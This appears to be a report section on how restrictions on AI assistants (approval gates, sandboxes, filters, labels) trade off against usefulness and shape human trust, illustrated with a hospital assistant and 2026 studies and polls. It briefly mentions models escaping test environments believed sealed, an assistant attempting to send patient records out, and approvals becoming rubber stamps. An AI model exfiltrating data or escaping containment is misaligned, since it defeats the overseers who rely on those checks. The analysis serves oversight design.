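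Schulman expected this pressure to grow as AI improves. He thought companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, since AI systems think and decide more quickly and don't need the same motivation or pay. In the earlier example, a rival that dropped all approvals would finish four tasks in the time a company that required approval for 20% of steps took to finish one.

The software company's experience partly supports this argument. Its internal target counted merged changes, not the quality of their review. That target was enough to make the company start approving some changes automatically towards the end of the study, without a competitor forcing it to.

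Competition is most likely to erode restrictions where output is easy to count and harm is hard to trace. It is less likely to do so where customers can see the harm and care about it. A hospital doesn't attract patients by preparing discharges in 17 minutes instead of 67, and a pharmacy that receives a dangerous order may stop accepting the assistant's messages.

Awkward restrictions can also fail because staff find ways around them. Babcock and colleagues named two likely causes: containment software that didn't work with researchers' usual tools or was too tedious to configure. They recommended testing prototypes with the people who would use them. At the hospital, a doctor who is tired of waiting might hide a dose change in the wording of a stock query.

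Suppose a strict setting prevents 90% of the leaks that would otherwise happen but leads 15% of staff to use an unprotected public chatbot instead. If everyone handles similar data, 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 100% = 23.5% of the leaks still happen. A looser setting that prevents only 80% of leaks, but that everyone is willing to use, lets through 20%, so it is safer as well as more useful.

### Firm boundaries and the cost of an incident

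A restriction in one place can permit more freedom in another. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, makes many permission prompts unnecessary. If a firm boundary lets the hospital reduce approvals from 20% of steps to 4%, the discharge takes 27 minutes instead of 67. OpenAI was able to resume training its models because it had cut off their internet access.

In the format experiments, some restrictions made the system more useful because ruling out impossible answers raised accuracy. These cases don't show that systems can always be made safer without reducing usefulness. A boundary brings little of this benefit when the work consists of sending things across it, as with dose changes, which will always have to leave the building.

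Incidents also take time. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, as much time as the same work would lose in a year if a restriction slowed it by 3%. The company's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, so avoiding one such pause a year probably wouldn't justify it. The stronger reasons for the monitoring are the harm incidents do to organisations such as Hugging Face and the risk of something worse. But a company that doesn't have to pay for harm to others has less reason to count it, so the competition argument is hard to answer by appealing to self-interest alone.

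The hospital bears more of the harm itself, because the people at risk are its own patients. Four hours of approvals a day over 250 working days comes to 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one pharmacist's job. Few hospitals would hesitate to pay for that if it stopped one fatal order a year, but if it stopped only one every 50 years, the pharmacist could probably prevent more deaths by spending those hours on the wards.

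## How the restrictions affect human trust

The pharmacist's 1,000 hours of approvals protect patients only if she reads what she approves. How carefully she reads depends partly on how much she trusts the assistant, and the restrictions may affect that trust. For example, if she knows that software has already checked each message, she may feel less need to check it herself.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

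In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people use automation such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They treated trust as an attitude, roughly a person's belief that the automation will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as giving a dose the system suggests without looking it up. Trustworthiness is how much trust the system merits, which depends on how reliably it does the task.

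People can rely on a system they don't trust. A nurse who doubts the assistant may still follow its advice at 3 a.m. because the pharmacist has gone home. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans said they trusted AI rarely or only sometimes. But only 27% had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. So a supervisor who counts how often staff use the assistant is measuring reliance and may learn little about trust.

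Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Lee and See use "misuse" for trusting a system too much and "disuse" for trusting it too little. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

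Trust can also be right on average but wrong on the tasks that matter. Suppose the assistant is right about stock 99% of the time and about unusual doses 80% of the time. A nurse who expects it to be right 95% of the time about everything may be well calibrated over a whole shift, but she trusts it too much on doses. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and her trust has none because she expects the same accuracy on every task.

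### Control over forecasts

People seem likely to trust a system more if they have some control over it. The best-known evidence is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon a forecasting formula after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do.

In their first experiment, participants forecast how well 20 school students had done on a maths test. They could earn more by being accurate, and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect statistical model. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

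In a later experiment, participants who could adjust a forecast by only 2 points were about as likely to use the model as those who could adjust it by 10. Participants who could make changes also performed better, because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, they were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use a model again.

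A little control increased reliance, and the third experiment suggests that it also increased trust. But the model was equally accurate whether or not people could adjust it. More reliance helped only because the model forecast better than the participants did. With a worse model, the same control might have encouraged people to rely on bad forecasts. If the hospital lets nurses edit the assistant's answers, they may use it more, but being able to edit the answers doesn't help them recognize which ones are right.

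### Control over an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether control improves trust in an AI agent. The researchers gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. For each task, the assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action.

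The experiment had four conditions with about 60 people in each. Participants in the first could edit the plan, those in the second could approve, correct or replace each action, those in the third could do both, and those in the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan and each execution to give the right result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one, and judged trust in the execution the same way.

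| | No control | Approves actions | Edits plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plan quality, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

(The figures for trust in the execution leave out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse.)

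Control made no significant difference to calibration or to the trust in the assistant that participants reported in a questionnaire at the end. Participants who had control over both stages reported more mental effort.

The 50% in the second row is the score someone would get by trusting every plan without reading it, since three of the six original plans had flaws. In the two conditions where nobody could edit the plans, participants couldn't tell the flawed plans from the correct ones and trusted about 87% of each.

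The effect on accuracy depended on where the assistant went wrong:

- **Currency exchange.** The original plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them when nobody could edit the plan. Participants who could edit it got the right result 10% to 13% of the time.
- **A trip to Japan.** The plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Approving each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%.
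- **Setting an alarm.** The plan was correct to begin with, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%.

These results don't contradict the forecasting experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues let people decide whether to use the model at all, whereas everyone in the newer study had to use the assistant. Control may make people more willing to adopt a system without helping them judge it.

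He, Demartini and Gadiraju chose their sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed a small one. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also far weaker than current models, and participants stood to lose only a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan or correct result. A newer assistant would make fewer mistakes, but its flawed plans would probably be at least as plausible, so there is little reason to expect people to spot the flaws more often.

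### Experienced users of Claude Code

An experiment that takes less than an hour can't show how trust develops over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better evidence, from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through Anthropic's API. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

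Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does in response to one message), while the most experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic also found that the longest turns had nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

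Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. The company describes the gradual change as a sign that users' trust in Claude grows over time.

This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has less need to interrupt, so switching off the prompts could raise the interruption rate by itself. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences as they learned the product. People who never came to trust Claude may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

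*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, reports a lower interruption rate of 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But users objected to Claude's work after about 46% of prompts. This rate was about the same when they left all the coding to Claude, so people who write no code may still be paying attention. Objections usually come after Claude has acted, which is often soon enough for code, because a programmer can change it back, but too late for a prescription that a pharmacy has already filled.

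### Learning or complacency

Suppose the network engineer used to approve every command and now lets Claude Code run them without asking. Perhaps the engineer has learned which tasks Claude does well, and the trust is better calibrated. Or perhaps nothing has gone wrong for months, and the engineer has stopped looking. Both can happen to the same person, who may have become quick to notice when Claude edits the wrong file but no longer reads the commands that delete things.

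The interruption rate doesn't show how many serious mistakes users catch. If 10% of turns contain a serious mistake, a user who interrupts 9% of turns could be catching nearly all of the mistakes or none of them.

There is some evidence that people become complacent. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, testers refused less often as a session went on, although fatigue may explain this. In the plan study, participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the study's assistant more, but were slightly worse at judging whether it had done the task correctly (a correlation of −0.20). Participants rated their own experience, and the correlation doesn't show that experience caused the misjudgements, but it doesn't support the idea that experience alone makes people better judges either.

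*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends habituation tests, which check whether reviewers notice clearly incorrect proposals. These proposals are harmless, and software blocks them even if a reviewer approves them. The hospital's planted errors are habituation tests.

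Suppose the pharmacist used to spend 40 seconds on each message and approve 92% of them, and now spends 10 seconds and approves 98%. The assistant may have improved and she may have become faster, or she may have stopped reading. If she still catches 95 of 100 planted errors, the change is mostly due to learning, but if she catches only 60, it is mostly due to complacency. If she catches 58 of 60 familiar errors but only 12 of 40 unusual ones, she has become both more skilled and more complacent.

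Trust will be harder to infer from people's settings in future because auto mode is now the default on several Claude Code plans. A new user may rely on automatic approval without having decided to trust it.

### Restrictions as a sign of danger

A visible restriction may make people think that a system is dangerous. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is unreliable, and then hears that the engineer has closed its pharmacy link. She believes that the engineer would do this 90% of the time if the assistant were unreliable, and 30% of the time as a precaution if it were reliable. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is unreliable is now

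(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

If the hospital instead starts every new assistant with the link closed, the closure is no evidence about this one, and her estimate should stay at 20%. Publishing the stages in advance also lets staff treat a strict start as routine and an unexpected return to an earlier stage as a warning.

Staff also need to know why the assistant was moved back to a stricter stage. If it was moved back for putting a patient's name in a stock query, they have reason to trust it less with private information, but not to doubt its correct answers about drug doses.

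Outsiders often can't tell a precaution from a response to a known problem. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 were a precaution, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in tests. Somebody who hears only that a company has restricted a model could mistake one kind of case for the other.

### Restrictions as reassurance

The opposite danger is that people feel protected and check less. Suppose the assistant gives 10 wrong doses in every 1,000 answers. Nurses catch 8 of them by checking the patient's record, so 2 reach patients. The hospital then adds a filter that stops 5 of the 10 and labels every answer it lets through "safety checked".

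If the nurses still catch 80% of the errors that reach them, only 1 wrong dose gets to a patient. But if the label reassures them so much that they catch only 40%, 3 wrong doses get through, and the ward is less safe than without the filter. The filter helps only if the nurses catch more than 60%.

Experiments on news headlines suggest that this could happen. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. The warnings made people slightly less likely to believe the marked headlines, but they also rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a comparison group did, apparently because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked them. A nurse could make the same inference about any answer that a filter releases.

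A warning attached to a particular answer can work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

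*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their stated trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. The hospital needs to know whether people would miss more of a system's mistakes if it had a label, but the survey didn't test this.

The evidence on refusals and on restrictions for agents is thinner still. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who see a model refuse dangerous requests become less careful with its ordinary answers. Nobody seems to have measured how carefully people check the rest of an agent's work after its outward channel is closed or an approval gate is added. Experiments on headlines and search engines are the nearest substitute, but a nurse who works with the same assistant every day may react differently from someone in a short online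 study.

The hospital could run the missing experiment itself by showing the "safety checked" label on half the wards, planting the same harmless test errors on all of them, and comparing how many the nurses catch in each group. In the meantime, a more specific label would probably be safer, such as "Software checked this for patient names. It did not check the dose." This would remind nurses that they still have to check the dose.

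### The supervisor's trust

Users judge the assistant mainly by the answers they see. The supervisor also sees the logs, the planted errors and the messages that the gate blocked, and uses them to decide what everyone else may do with the assistant. A nurse who trusts the assistant too much may accept one wrong dose, while a supervisor who does so may lead the hospital to stop checking thousands of messages.

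The supervisor also has to decide separately how much to trust the restrictions. If the firewall blocks an attempt to send patient records to an unknown address, the engineer should trust the assistant less and has some evidence that the firewall works. A nurse who never hears about the attempt has no reason to change her mind about either.

Several failures in 2026 involved too much trust in a restriction. OpenAI, before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, in Irregular's tests, were deliberately testing dangerous abilities, so neither assumed the models were harmless. But both wrongly believed that their test environments were sealed.

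Approvals can mislead a supervisor in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the written policy suggests. The hospital's policy may require a pharmacist to approve each changed dose. If she approves them all without reading, the assistant is changing doses by itself, and the supervisor is trusting a check that no longer happens.

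### Public trust after the incidents of 2026

Most people never see the logs or the restrictions, so they have to judge AI systems from their own use, the news and what companies tell them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of Americans conducted from July 29 to August 10, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

Surveys taken after the summer's incidents found little trust in AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

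The evidence that the incidents changed people's minds about AI is weak. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but with 1,277 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Distrust was already common in February, when 58% told YouGov (2026) that they didn't trust AI much or at all.

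Heavy users of AI are somewhat less negative about it than other people. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy users gave a negative answer to one question about AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Good experiences may improve people's opinions, or people who already like AI may use it more. The survey came before the incidents, so it can't show whether users and non-users reacted to them differently.

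The public wants restrictions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

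People can want restrictions without trusting a system more for having them. These polls don't show whether people trusted OpenAI more because it paused training, or less because it had needed to. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, but the published results don't show how that news affected their trust.

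Low trust in a company's leaders may also be well calibrated. A person who learns that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks has a good reason to doubt its oversight, even if its chatbot answers their questions correctly. More reassuring messages wouldn't address the reason for that doubt, and if they raised trust without oversight improving, they would make calibration worse.

The hospital's patients are in a similar position, since they may never see the assistant that helped prepare their prescriptions. Telling them that a pharmacist approves every changed dose might reassure them even if she doesn't read the messages. The hospital could also publish the share of planted errors she stops and have someone outside the hospital check the figure.
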